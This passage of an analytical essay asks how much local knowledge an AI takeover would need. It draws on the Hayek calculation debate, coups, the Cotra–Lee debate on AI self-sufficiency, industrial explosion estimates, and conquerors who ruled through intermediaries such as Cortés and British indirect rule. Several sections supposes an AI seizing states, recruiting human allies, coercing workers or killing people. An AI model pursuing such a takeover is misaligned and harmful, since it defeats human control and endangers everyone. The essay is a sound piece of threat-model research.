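With 100 managers and α = 0.2, the expression in brackets is about 1.204. To meet the condition, a headquarters that can handle 50 of the managers needs a coordination gain above 2.41, while one that can handle all 100 needs a gain above only 1.20. If coordination made effort 1.5 times as productive, only the headquarters with the larger capacity would meet the condition. Missing the threshold doesn't prove that local control is better, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

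The model assumes that AI can turn local knowledge into something headquarters can own, which is the most disputed step. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support this assumption with outside evidence, such as driverless cars and systems that learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts. They concede that people still do better in rare situations with little data, but expect this advantage to shrink. They also note that headquarters' own knowledge may become transferable, which could let local managers take over some of its work.

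Other assumptions favour the centre less obviously. The coordination gain is the same whichever branches headquarters combines and however many there are. In the second version, headquarters owns either all the branches or none, even though a headquarters that can handle 50 could own just those 50. Most importantly, the managers cannot make deals with each other. Under local control in the model, separate owners each bargain with headquarters and have no market between them, whereas Hayek argued for local control because prices would coordinate the people on the spot. The threshold might well be higher in a model where managers could trade.

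Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite some early evidence. For example, retail chains moved decisions from shops to head office, and the share of American industries held by their four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Most of this happened before modern AI, so although it fits the prediction, it can't show whether AI will codify the knowledge that earlier computers could not.

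### Knowledge that does not exist yet

In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, predicted that planning would grow because "access to all kinds of data" would let people find the invisible hand of the market. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) calls this about as pure a statement of the case for computerised planning as one could find. Economists of the Austrian school usually reply that a lack of data was never the main problem. *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate* (Phelan and Wenzel, 2023) supposes that every limit on the volume, speed and variety of data has disappeared, and concludes that a planner still could not replace the market, because the market does more than collect scattered information.

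In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, Lynne Kiesling argues that defenders of planning confuse computation with what Mises called economic calculation, which uses market prices to compare the uses of a resource. Without those prices, even a faster computer lacks the data to make the comparison.

The Cosmos Institute's essay, which criticises Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, puts more weight on entrepreneurs. It retells the economist Israel Kirzner's story about a mother who pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child. The toy is some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She knew all the relevant facts but had not noticed what she could do with them. The story is a poor example of knowledge that no planner could have, because a more intelligent system should be better at noticing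 new uses for familiar things and could consider far more combinations than a person.

The essay's stronger example is the Sony Walkman, which Akio Morita launched in 1979 although the company's surveys kept finding no demand for a tape player that could not record. People had not used one and could not say they wanted it. Their demand arose partly because the product existed, so even a complete record of their preferences in 1978 would have missed it.

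But this shows only that somebody had to make the Walkman and offer it for sale. Morita was a kind of planner, an executive who overruled his staff and committed the company's money. An AI in charge of an electronics industry could also make a trial batch and see who bought one, but it would lack rivals who disagree with it and can back their own judgement. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, report that about 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and that only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 survived for five years. In their view, markets made plenty of mistakes but did better than planners because losses soon ended those mistakes. They think AI makes Hayek's problem of gathering knowledge much easier but does not fully solve the problem of calculation, and that an AI planner would need some other way to detect waste. A planner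 could set up such a check, but it would have to be willing to admit its own mistakes.

No one has proved that the need for discovery makes planning impossible. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) begins to restate Mises's system in formal logic and includes a computer check that the system's basic axioms are consistent. It leaves the most relevant theorem, that no algorithm can solve the planner's problem, for later work. Until someone proves that theorem, the discovery argument rests on cases like the Walkman and on the record of planned economies, whose planners had neither modern computers nor AI.

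Some AI developers side with the Austrians. DBx (2026), on the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes a statement in which the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek and denied that planning fails "because of insufficient intelligence". DBx adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can, which is too strong if it means that AI changes nothing. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay made the better point that its arguments rule out a completely planned economy but not one far more centralised than today's. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make claims only about the second kind of economy, so both sides could be right.

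An AI that had taken over would also differ from the planners in this debate, who are supposed to give people what they want. The Walkman matters to a ruler that cares whether people enjoy their music. An AI with its own aims would not need to discover what consumers would pay for, except so far as it depended on their work or goodwill. It also would not need market prices to work out what it gives up by using steel in one place rather than another. As Fernández Salguero recounts, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that a planning calculation produces its own accounting prices, which measure how scarce each input is relative to the plan's goal. Mises's objection is much weaker against a planner with a single goal than against one that must weigh the wishes of millions.

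Such a planner would still have to run trials to discover which new machines and methods work. Kantorovich's prices are also only as accurate as the figures used to calculate them. If a plant manager overstates what a furnace can produce, or nobody has reported that it is broken, the accounting price of steel will be wrong, and a better algorithm will not correct it.

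## How much local knowledge does a takeover need?

The critics' first premise is that gaining and keeping power, and not just planning an economy efficiently, takes a great deal of local knowledge. The two are different because a planner with the wrong figures for a furnace wastes steel, but rulers can waste a lot of steel and stay in power.

How much local knowledge an AI would need depends on the stage of the takeover. It would have to seize control, disable whoever resisted and hold on to power. It would also have to maintain the parts of the economy that supply its hardware with electricity, spare parts and chips. Hayek and Scott wrote mostly about a different task, making people better off, which the AI may not attempt.

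### Ruling badly and staying in power

A usurper needs only enough output to keep itself going and to supply whoever enforces its orders. Soviet collectivisation shows that a regime can meet that need while managing production very badly.

From late 1929 Stalin's government forced some 25 million peasant households to pool their land and animals in collective farms. According to official figures in Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR*, the grain harvest fell from 73 million tonnes in 1928 to just under 70 million in 1931. The number of cattle fell from 70 million to 38 million by 1933, partly because peasants slaughtered animals rather than surrender them. But the state's grain collection rose from 11 million tonnes in 1928 to 23 million in 1931, or from about 15 to 33 per cent of the harvest. The government stayed in power despite the famine of 1932–33, which killed between five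 and nine million people.

The government still suffered for its ignorance of farming. About half the country's horses died, and the state had to find tractors to replace them. In March 1930 peasant resistance forced Stalin to temporarily halt collectivization, and within months the share of households in collective farms dropped from over half to under a quarter. Later the government let each household keep its own small plot. Officials in Moscow never had to learn how to farm, because the peasants who knew how were still doing the work.

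Tanzania's government did worse at getting hold of the crops. It began asking people to form socialist villages in 1967 and made the moves compulsory in 1973, but the policy had unravelled by the end of the decade (Lal 2012, *Self-Reliance and the State*). The cashew crop, a major export, fell from about 145,000 tonnes in 1973–74 to under 20,000 by the late 1980s, partly because many farmers now lived too far from their trees. Low official prices and a plant disease also contributed. President Nyerere nonetheless stayed in office until he retired in 1985, and his party has governed ever since.

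Lal objects to Scott's description of villagisation as an attempt to make people easier to control. The government also wanted to bring schools and clinics within reach, and its officials wavered over how much help villagers could claim from the state. If she is right, Tanzania's rulers did care about welfare, largely failed to deliver it, and kept power anyway. But while they could decide where farmers lived, they could not make them tend distant trees. An AI that depended on what people produced could face the same difficulty.

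Both governments already held power when they began, and both had officials who had grown up in the country. The two cases are therefore good evidence that rulers can survive great ignorance of the work they direct, but they don't show that an outsider could have seized either country. Foreign conquerors are a closer match for an AI because they also start as outsiders who have to take power.

### Seizing a state that already runs

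People who seize a government don't have to build one. In *Coup d'État* (1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak describes how plotters infiltrate a small but crucial part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. Most tax collectors and police officers then keep working for whoever gives the orders. Similarly, Grace (2022) observes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a factory's owner benefits from the thinking of the people who built it, even if nobody wrote that thinking down and the owner could not explain it.

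Luttwak's plotters still need a lot of local knowledge, but it concerns people and timing. They must find out which military units are close enough to intervene, whom their soldiers would really follow, and which officers they can approach without giving themselves away. They can learn little of this from an organisation chart. They don't have to defeat the rest of the army, as long as it stays in barracks until the coup is over.

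Whether a coup succeeds depends largely on what officers believe about one another. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to do what he expects the others to do. Plotters succeed by making it look as if they have already won, which is why they head for the broadcasting station. Among coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, Singh found that those by top commanders succeeded about two-thirds of the time, those by middle-ranking officers about 40% of the time, and those from the lower ranks somewhat over a quarter of the time.

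Commanders have advantages besides knowledge, such as being able to call a meeting and tell everyone what is about to happen. Even so, about a third of their coup attempts failed. The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and they gave up within three days. They had left Boris Yeltsin free, and state television showed him defying them from the top of a tank.

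These studies offer evidence both for and against the argument that a lack of local knowledge would hinder a takeover. A usurper could take over a working state while knowing almost nothing about how its power stations or hospitals run. But the usurper would have to judge what particular officers believe and whom they trust, and even people who had served beside their fellow officers for decades often misjudged them. An AI would also have to convince the officers that it, or the humans it was working through, would win.

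A coup captures only one state. Luttwak's method requires a political centre that controls the rest of the country, and the world has no such centre. An AI would have to stage coups in many capitals, each with its own officers and loyalties, or capture one very powerful state and use it against the others. The second route would require less local knowledge to seize power but more to rule the defeated countries.

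### Killing the people who keep the power on

Disabling opponents generally takes less knowledge than governing them, because an attacker can stop a system by breaking one necessary part, while an operator has to keep every necessary part working. This advantage is much smaller for an attacker who relies on the same system. Today's AI systems need people to make their chips, repair the buildings they run in and supply their electricity.

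In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposed a milestone for the end of AI's dependence on people in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy itself. But takeover may not require self-sufficiency. Cotra adds that an AI might take over and keep robust control while still depending on people for important physical work.

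Machines would have to operate and repair the grid from the start, because parts of it would begin to fail soon after the people disappeared. Cooling systems and buildings would need maintenance and spare parts over the following months. New chips would be less urgent. If a tenth of the surviving chips failed each year, for example, about 35 per cent would still work after ten years and about 4 per cent after thirty. Cotra expects that more efficient software could let the AI run more copies of itself on the same hardware for a while, but eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers and build new power stations.

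Timothy B. Lee doubts that an AI would know how to run chip factories without their human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), his debate with Cotra, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. TSMC's difficulties in staffing its Arizona plant make the worry reasonable, although his estimate of decades is a guess. If it is about right, and chips fail at roughly the rate assumed above, an AI that lost those workers would run out of hardware before it learned to do their jobs.

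Cotra replies that companies have a strong commercial reason to automate chip making, so they will train AI systems on the tasks that the Taiwanese workers perform. An AI trained this way would already have the knowledge before any takeover. Cotra also replies that a sufficiently general system could do an unfamiliar job badly at first, then improve by trial and error. It would need enough working chips and time to allow for its mistakes.

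Lee questioned the commercial incentive to replace factory staff. He thought factories had probably automated most routine tasks already, and that if staff don't slow a factory down, replacing them saves only their wages. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that a shortage of people with hard-to-write-down expertise might be what prevents companies from building them. If so, companies have the most reason to capture the knowledge that is hardest to transfer.

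### Hanson and Yudkowsky on doing without everyone else

The same disagreement arose in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. The posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson reposted parts of his essay *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), which argues that people who write about the future expect far too much self-sufficiency, perhaps because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. Specialists who work near one another get much better at their work, and trade among them has made the modern world rich.

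One of Hanson's examples is the self-sufficient space colony. A self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build, yet hardly anyone wants one. He found the same mistake in stories about a small team that takes over everything after a sudden breakthrough. The team's technology would have to improve without advances from anywhere else and be enough to overpower everyone else. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but small groups that trade also improve and stay ahead of them.

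Yudkowsky agreed that most technologies are like this. A company that writes better software still has to buy chips and electricity, and cannot improve either by writing software. He guessed that if a modern computer reached the Soviet Union of 1950, its owners could not use it to take over the world, because the factories that make its chips would not exist. But he thought that a factory able to assemble objects from atoms might make its own solar cells, spare parts and further factories. He called this swallowing its supply chain. A group that owned such a factory could apply each improvement to everything it used, without waiting for suppliers.

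Yudkowsky conceded several points to Hanson, though. He accepted that self-replication comes in degrees, and that a machine might make 99 per cent of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside. He thought Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of such factories, had been too optimistic about debugging, because Drexler assumed that any faulty part would fail at once, visibly and without side effects. He also accepted that a group with self-copying machines would still need weapons or some other means of governing, which would take much more engineering.

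Local knowledge would matter most for the missing 1 per cent, since the part a machine cannot make probably takes unusual skill. Hanson's comments point to another gap, which is that full automation does not imply self-sufficiency. Automated plants might each specialise and ship parts to one another, as human firms do.

Hanson's argument is strong if a laboratory tries to outgrow the rest of the world on its own, or if an AI kills its suppliers early. It is much weaker if an AI captures existing industry with the staff in place, because that AI would own both sides of every trade and keep the benefits of specialisation. Grace expects AI systems that are moderately more capable than people. Such systems would have no more reason than a household does to build up a private stock of technology instead of selling their work. Gradual dependence on AI is therefore more likely than a sudden break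 with the human economy, and it would give AI systems time to learn local knowledge by working within that economy.

### How fast could a machine economy grow?

In 2008 neither side had numbers for a self-sufficient economy. Estimates published since then are mostly about speed. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and from companion tables of each industry's equipment and buildings. He assumes that AI can do any human work at a competitive cost and that no new technology appears.

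The method extends Leontief's equation, *x* = A*x* + *d*. In simplified form, the calculation replaces *d*, the goods that go to consumers, with investment in new capacity. If K is the table of how much equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output, and *g* is the growth rate, then

*x* = A*x* + *g*K*x*.

The task is to find the rate *g* at which every industry can grow together. Suppose an economy has one kind of machine, and each makes the equivalent of 1.5 machines a year. If half a machine's worth goes on materials, energy and repairs, each machine adds one new machine a year, and the economy doubles annually. Using the American tables, with robots and chips included, Binder also gets a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and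 has no workers for extra factories.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, likewise estimated that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year. Economists who grant the premise mostly accept the general direction of these results. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

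Getting started would take longer. Binder calculates that if suitable AI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, and robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. An AI that wanted to do without people would therefore depend on human workers until the robots were built.

The tables record how much copper and machining an industry buys, but not the skill of its workers. *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the technical post behind Binder's essay, assumes that human labour has been automated and estimates how fast physical capital can then reproduce itself. That is a legitimate question, but the estimate applies to an economy whose machines can already run every industry it needs. It is not evidence about how long the machines would take to learn to run them.

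Binder argues that if people still had to perform one task in twenty, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of labour, because the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to the one that remained. This assumes that the freed workers could do the remaining task. They could if it were lifting boxes, but an accountant could not replace a technician with fifteen years' practice at adjusting a lithography machine. Tacit knowledge could therefore slow growth even if only a tiny share of the work required it. The argument also assumes that the workers are willing, which an AI that had just seized power could not take for granted.

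### How many people would an AI have to keep?

An AI that ruled through human workers might need less expertise from each of them than employers do now. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin with AI systems directing human labour, before robots replace it. Cotra and Lee discuss a similar arrangement, in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI instructs. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. This gets around a shortage of experts only if the AI can put its instructions into words, so it would help more with following a wiring diagram than with judging by feel when a bolt is tight enough.

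Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Nobody has made a proper count, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number as it falls. She asked whether a largely automated AI civilisation might manage with only thousands. Lee thought it could not, because the remaining jobs are in many different places. Even if machines do 99 per cent of the work, a mine in Chile needs someone on site, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl through ducts to connect cables.

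They also disagree widely about when the number could reach zero. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that existing robots mainly lack good enough AI to control them, while Lee points to clumsy hands and joints that wear out. Cotra also gives some weight to a route that skips humanoid robots, in which AI systems direct laboratory work until they have tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee thinks that route would itself probably take decades.

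The number of people an AI needs affects what it has to know. If a few hundred were enough, it could rely on volunteers or coerce a small group, as Cotra points out, and it would have to understand only those people well. If it needed tens of millions at thousands of sites, it would be closer to the position of the Soviet government in 1930, which could survive a terrible harvest but could not have survived if the peasants had stopped sowing.

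## How have conquerors ruled places they did not understand?

Unlike Stalin's officials, foreign conquerors often could not speak to the people they meant to rule. Those who succeeded usually depended on informants, people who willingly or unwillingly give an outside power local knowledge or skills. The informants expected something in return, and some later changed sides.

### Cortés and the Tlaxcaltecs

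Hernán Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed there in 1519 with about 500 men. In August 1521, he and his allies took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, treats this as a precedent for an AI takeover, along with Francisco Pizarro's conquest of Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three men had tiny forces, and their technology was better than their enemies' but not vastly better. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would not need godlike powers or much data about the world to take over if it learned quickly and was somewhat more cunning than its opponents.

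Cortés learned most of what he needed from other people. At first he could speak to the Aztecs only through two interpreters. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard shipwrecked years earlier among the Maya, translated between Spanish and Maya. Malintzin, a woman the Maya had given to the Spaniards, translated between Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. According to the University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*, contemporaries noted her skill at turning enemies into allies.

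Cortés still misread much of what he saw. According to an article on HistoryNet, he had beaten a Maya army without realising that most of its soldiers were conscripted commoners. So he was overconfident when he reached Tlaxcala, a confederacy that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs put a small party in his path to test his intentions, and he sent horsemen to seize it. Within weeks he was down to about 250 Spaniards and ten wounded horses. Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, a study of the Tlaxcaltec general of that name, thinks Cortés's defeat was by then inevitable.

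Tlaxcala's internal politics saved Cortés. Two of its four provinces were competing for dominance. Xicotencatl, the heir to one, commanded the army and wanted to fight on, while Maxixcatl, who ruled the other, favoured peace. Tlaxcaltec losses were heavy, and Spanish guns and cavalry could break up enemy formations, which a Tlaxcaltec army could then attack. The council chose an alliance with the Spanish. Hassig doubts that Cortés knew which of the rulers was really on his side.

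The Tlaxcaltecs gave Cortés tens of thousands of warriors, food, a refuge, and knowledge of the terrain and Aztec methods of war. They probably also chose one of his targets. Soon after the alliance began, the Spaniards massacred the nobles of Cholula, claiming to have discovered a plot with a hidden Aztec army. Hassig finds no evidence of that army. Cholula was not on the road to Tenochtitlan, but it had recently deserted Tlaxcala for the Aztecs, and the massacre returned it to Tlaxcala's side. If Hassig is right, the Tlaxcaltecs used Cortés's ignorance to settle their own quarrel. He could hardly check what they told him, because he relied on them to identify his enemies.

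Cortés's allies demanded more from him when he was weak. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. Navarrete (2021), in *La guerra según los indígenas conquistadores*, reports that the Tlaxcaltec rulers demanded better terms, including lordship over three neighbouring cities, before they would feed the survivors. During the final siege the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards in one battle, and many of Cortés's allies left.

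By then, however, Cortés could turn to the city of Texcoco instead. He had backed a rival claimant there before the siege, which gave him troops, supplies and a base near the capital. He had also hanged Xicotencatl as the siege was about to begin, officially for desertion. Hassig thinks he did it because he no longer depended so heavily on Tlaxcala and could risk removing an opponent there.

### Whose conquest was it?

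Historians dispute the claim that 500 men toppled an empire. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that a handful of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires, and Navarrete describes the war as mainly a conflict among Mesoamericans. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. In one region, a Mixtec lord agreed with Cortés to subdue his neighbours in the Spanish king's name, and did so with his own men and no Spaniards.

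This makes the conquest weaker evidence for what a small force can do alone. But it supports Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. Cortés could succeed without understanding Mexican politics as well as the Tlaxcaltecs did, as long as he was useful to people who understood it.

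Disease is the other main objection. Matthew Barnett and other readers told Kokotajlo that smallpox and other Old World diseases did more than technology or strategy to destroy the American empires. Kokotajlo answered that disease killed Cortés's allies too, and that Albuquerque succeeded without it. The history of the Aztec conquest partly supports him. Smallpox killed Maxixcatl, Cortés's best friend in Tlaxcala, and it arrived only after Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled through him for months. In Peru, though, an epidemic killed the Inca ruler and led to a war between his sons just before Pizarro came. So disease is a good reason to doubt that so few men could have beaten a healthy and united empire, but a weaker reason to doubt that an outsider can get by on other people's knowledge, as Cortés and Pizarro both did.

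Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better. He thinks the Spaniards' advantage was their experience of dealing with unfamiliar peoples. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he checked this against a nineteenth-century history and found that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs. General knowledge of how conquests go may therefore make up for some missing local knowledge. Modern governments, unlike the Incas, can also read about earlier conquests.

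### Pizarro's puppet emperor

Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He seized the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Peoples the Incas had conquered were glad to help the Spaniards. The Huancas of the Mantaro valley kept accounts of what they gave, probably on knotted cords, and one of their lords presented the accounts as *Memoria de los indios que yo Don Jerónimo Guacrapaucar di al marquez*. For Pizarro's march to Cusco, the Inca capital, the Huancas supplied 837 porters and 9,155 fanegas of maize, or about half a million litres. They recorded 102 men and 20 women as lost on that march.

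The same accounts show why an intermediary may find it hard to change sides. Inca forces attacked the Huancas at least three times for having helped Pizarro. When the Spaniards fought among themselves, a rival faction plundered the Huancas for the same reason.

Manco Inca, the young prince whom Pizarro installed as a puppet emperor, turned against the Spaniards. *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (Cartwright, 2022) describes how he persuaded them to let him leave Cusco on a pilgrimage by promising to bring back a golden statue. He returned with an army of perhaps 100,000. According to HistoryNet, neither the Spaniards nor their native spies knew a rebellion was coming. There were 196 Spaniards in the city, and Manco's generals wiped out two columns that Pizarro sent to relieve them.

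The city held out, partly because other native peoples fought for the Spaniards and brought in food at night. Manco's soldiers were mostly farmers and had to go home for the harvest. The revolt killed more than 700 Spaniards, but afterwards the Spaniards made Manco's brother emperor and continued to rule. They survived Manco's defection because they had other intermediaries.

In 1570 Spain sent a small group of Jesuit missionaries to Virginia. Their translator was Paquiquineo, a local man who had lived among the Spaniards and become a Catholic. After the ships left, he led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans, according to The New York Review of Books. Expeditions that trusted the wrong informant seldom became famous, so famous conquests are a biased sample of what happens when invaders rely on local informants.

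### Indirect rule in India and Nigeria

Britain made reliance on intermediaries into a system called indirect rule, in which it controlled a territory's defence and diplomacy but left most of the governing to local rulers. Iyer and Weir (2024) report in *The Colonial Legacy in India* that Indian princes ruled 45 per cent of the subcontinent's area and 23 per cent of its people after 1858. In the rest, about a thousand senior civil servants administered well over 200 million people through a huge Indian staff.

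The princes owed their security largely to the mutiny of 1857. Before it, the British had been annexing their states, in some cases because a ruler had died without a natural heir. Indian soldiers then outnumbered British soldiers in India by more than five to one. Many of them believed that the cartridges for the army's new rifle were greased with beef and pork fat, which would have offended both Hindus and Muslims. Their officers badly underestimated the anger this caused, and much of the Bengal army rebelled. Many princes sent soldiers and equipment to help the British. In return, the Crown stopped annexing their states and promised to recognise their adopted heirs. From then on, it also kept a higher proportion of British soldiers among its troops in India.

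Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, found that direct British rule left areas with fewer schools, health centres and roads decades after independence than rule by local princes did. The British had annexed the better farmland, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Iyer instead used the states that Britain annexed between 1848 and 1856 because the ruler had no natural heir, which was largely a matter of chance. Iyer and Weir found that the gap had closed by 2001. The earlier gap is consistent with distant officials governing worse because they knew less, but the princes also had different incentives and budgets, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

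Frederick Lugard, who conquered northern Nigeria for Britain in the early 1900s, had too few officers and too little money to govern it directly. The Muslim emirs already had courts, tax collectors and a chain of officials down to the villages. Lugard kept the emirs who submitted, replaced those who resisted, and put British residents beside them as advisers. In *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922), he named decentralisation and continuity as the two principles of good administration. He wanted officers to return to the same districts after leave, because people were slow to trust a stranger. By the late 1930s, according to Anthony Kirk-Greene's *The Thin White Line* (1980), Nigeria had 386 British administrators for about 20 million people, or roughly one for every 50,000.

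The emirs' loyalty mattered most in an emergency. In 1906 rebels at Satiru, near Sokoto, destroyed a British-led force while most of Lugard's troops were far away. The sultan of Sokoto sided with the British and sent men against the rebels. If he had joined them, Lugard might have lost the north. In return for such loyalty, Britain protected the emirs' authority and kept most Christian missionaries, and so their schools, out of the emirates.

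The African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change?* explains that many communities in south-eastern Nigeria made decisions through councils and had no single ruler, so the British appointed "warrant chiefs", whose power came mainly from colonial decree. Many of the chiefs had little standing among their own people and used their position to enrich themselves. In 1929, when a chief's agent began counting women and livestock, women feared a new tax and protested across the region. Troops killed more than fifty of them. The government then commissioned studies of how the communities had governed themselves, and replaced the warrant chiefs with councils.

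As a general explanation of this contrast, John Gerring and his co-authors argue in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011) that a dominant power is more likely to rule indirectly where the weaker territory already has strong state institutions. By that reasoning, a modern country is easier to rule through intermediaries than a region of independent villages, because its ministries already collect information and pass on orders.

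### Occupied western Europe

Germany relied on local officials to run occupied western Europe. The Germans knew a good deal about France, but they had far too few people to run its railways, tax offices and town halls. In 1942 they had fewer than 3,000 police in occupied France, compared with about 100,000 French police. That July, French officers arrested nearly 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for deportation, using a card index that the French police had compiled. The plan had been to arrest about twice as many, but some officers leaked warnings.

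The 1940 armistice left France with its own government, at Vichy, and required it to pay the costs of the occupation. Germany set these at 400 million francs a day, equivalent to about a third of France's prewar annual output each year. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman, 1996) concludes from this and other occupations that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996) calls Liberman's answer firm but heavily qualified. *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy* (2019), a historical blog post, estimates that most of continental Europe added only 10 to 15 per cent to Germany's economy in any year of the war.

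Such an arrangement broke down in Denmark. The country kept its king, parliament and police, and Germany needed very few officials there. In August 1943, after a wave of strikes, the Danish government refused German demands for emergency measures, including the death penalty for sabotage, and stopped functioning. Germany imposed martial law, and senior Danish civil servants kept the country running. But when the Germans tried to deport Denmark's Jews that October, Danes helped about 7,000 of them escape to Sweden.

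### Iraq without the Baathists

In Iraq the occupiers dismissed many of the people they needed. The Coalition Provisional Authority, an American-led body, governed the country for just over a year after the 2003 invasion. Its Order 1, issued on 16 May, barred the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment. It also removed other full party members from the top three levels of management in ministries, hospitals and universities. A week later, Order 2 dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. Most estimates of the jobs lost under Order 1 range from 30,000 to 50,000, though some are as high as 100,000. Order 2 affected nearly 400,000 members of the armed forces.

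*Hard Lessons* (2009), the history by the American inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, reports that the ministries lost many of their experienced managers. Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2016) concluded that the early decisions on removing Baathists did serious and lasting damage, and that removing only the top three party ranks would have done much less. Many dismissed officers later joined the insurgency.

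Paul Bremer, who ran the authority, replied that the army had already dissolved itself when its soldiers went home, and that recalling it would have alienated the Shia and the Kurds. The soldiers had indeed gone home, but American officers had been planning to recall some units. The insurgency also had other causes, such as looting and too few foreign troops, so nobody can say how much of it the two orders caused.

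Bremer came to regret how the authority carried out Order 1. It left enforcement to Iraqi politicians, and a commission under Ahmed Chalabi, a returned exile, applied the rules more widely than the Americans had intended, including to thousands of schoolteachers. As at Cholula, an outsider had let people with their own grudges decide who the enemy was.

### How long do intermediaries keep their leverage?

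Rulers who know very little about a place can govern it through local intermediaries, who have leverage for as long as the rulers cannot replace them. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups in eastern Congo, describes how intermediaries can lose that leverage. Groups relied more on a village chief when he was powerful relative to them. Over time, they collected more of the taxes themselves and took over his role in administering justice. The study interprets indirect rule as a temporary arrangement for rulers who lack information or legitimacy.

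In Mexico, Spain first established control quickly by giving local elites the right to collect taxes and labour, and later moved to direct rule (Garfias and Sellars 2017). Tlaxcala kept some autonomy through the sixteenth century but not the position it had fought for. In *Native conquistadors* (2021), on Oxford University Press's blog, the archaeologist David Carballo suggests this was because the Tlaxcaltecs expected Spain to rule as Mesoamerican empires usually did, demanding tribute but leaving their subjects' politics and religion alone.

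An AI could recruit people much as Cortés did, by offering them help against their rivals. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers become the real rulers of the winning side. Nobody in this scenario has to intend a takeover, just as Maxixcatl did not intend to found a Spanish colony.

In some ways an AI would be better placed than a conqueror. When one of Lugard's officers retired, much of what he knew about his district went with him. An AI could store what informants told it and copy that knowledge to every other instance, so informants with only facts to offer would lose their leverage once they had shared them. Those with a tacit skill would keep their leverage for longer. An AI could also question hundreds of people at once and compare their answers, whereas Cortés heard nearly everything through one chain of interpreters.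 That would make a deception like the one at Cholula harder, though not if all the informants wanted the same thing. Speed would help less with winning trust. The Tlaxcaltecs allied with Cortés only after weeks of fighting and argument, and they sealed the alliance by marrying their daughters to his captains.

An AI cannot marry into a ruling family, and people might or might not unite against something that isn't human. Hassig points out that the Tlaxcaltecs, Aztecs and others had separate interests in 1519, and that the idea of a common Indian cause against the Spaniards came later.

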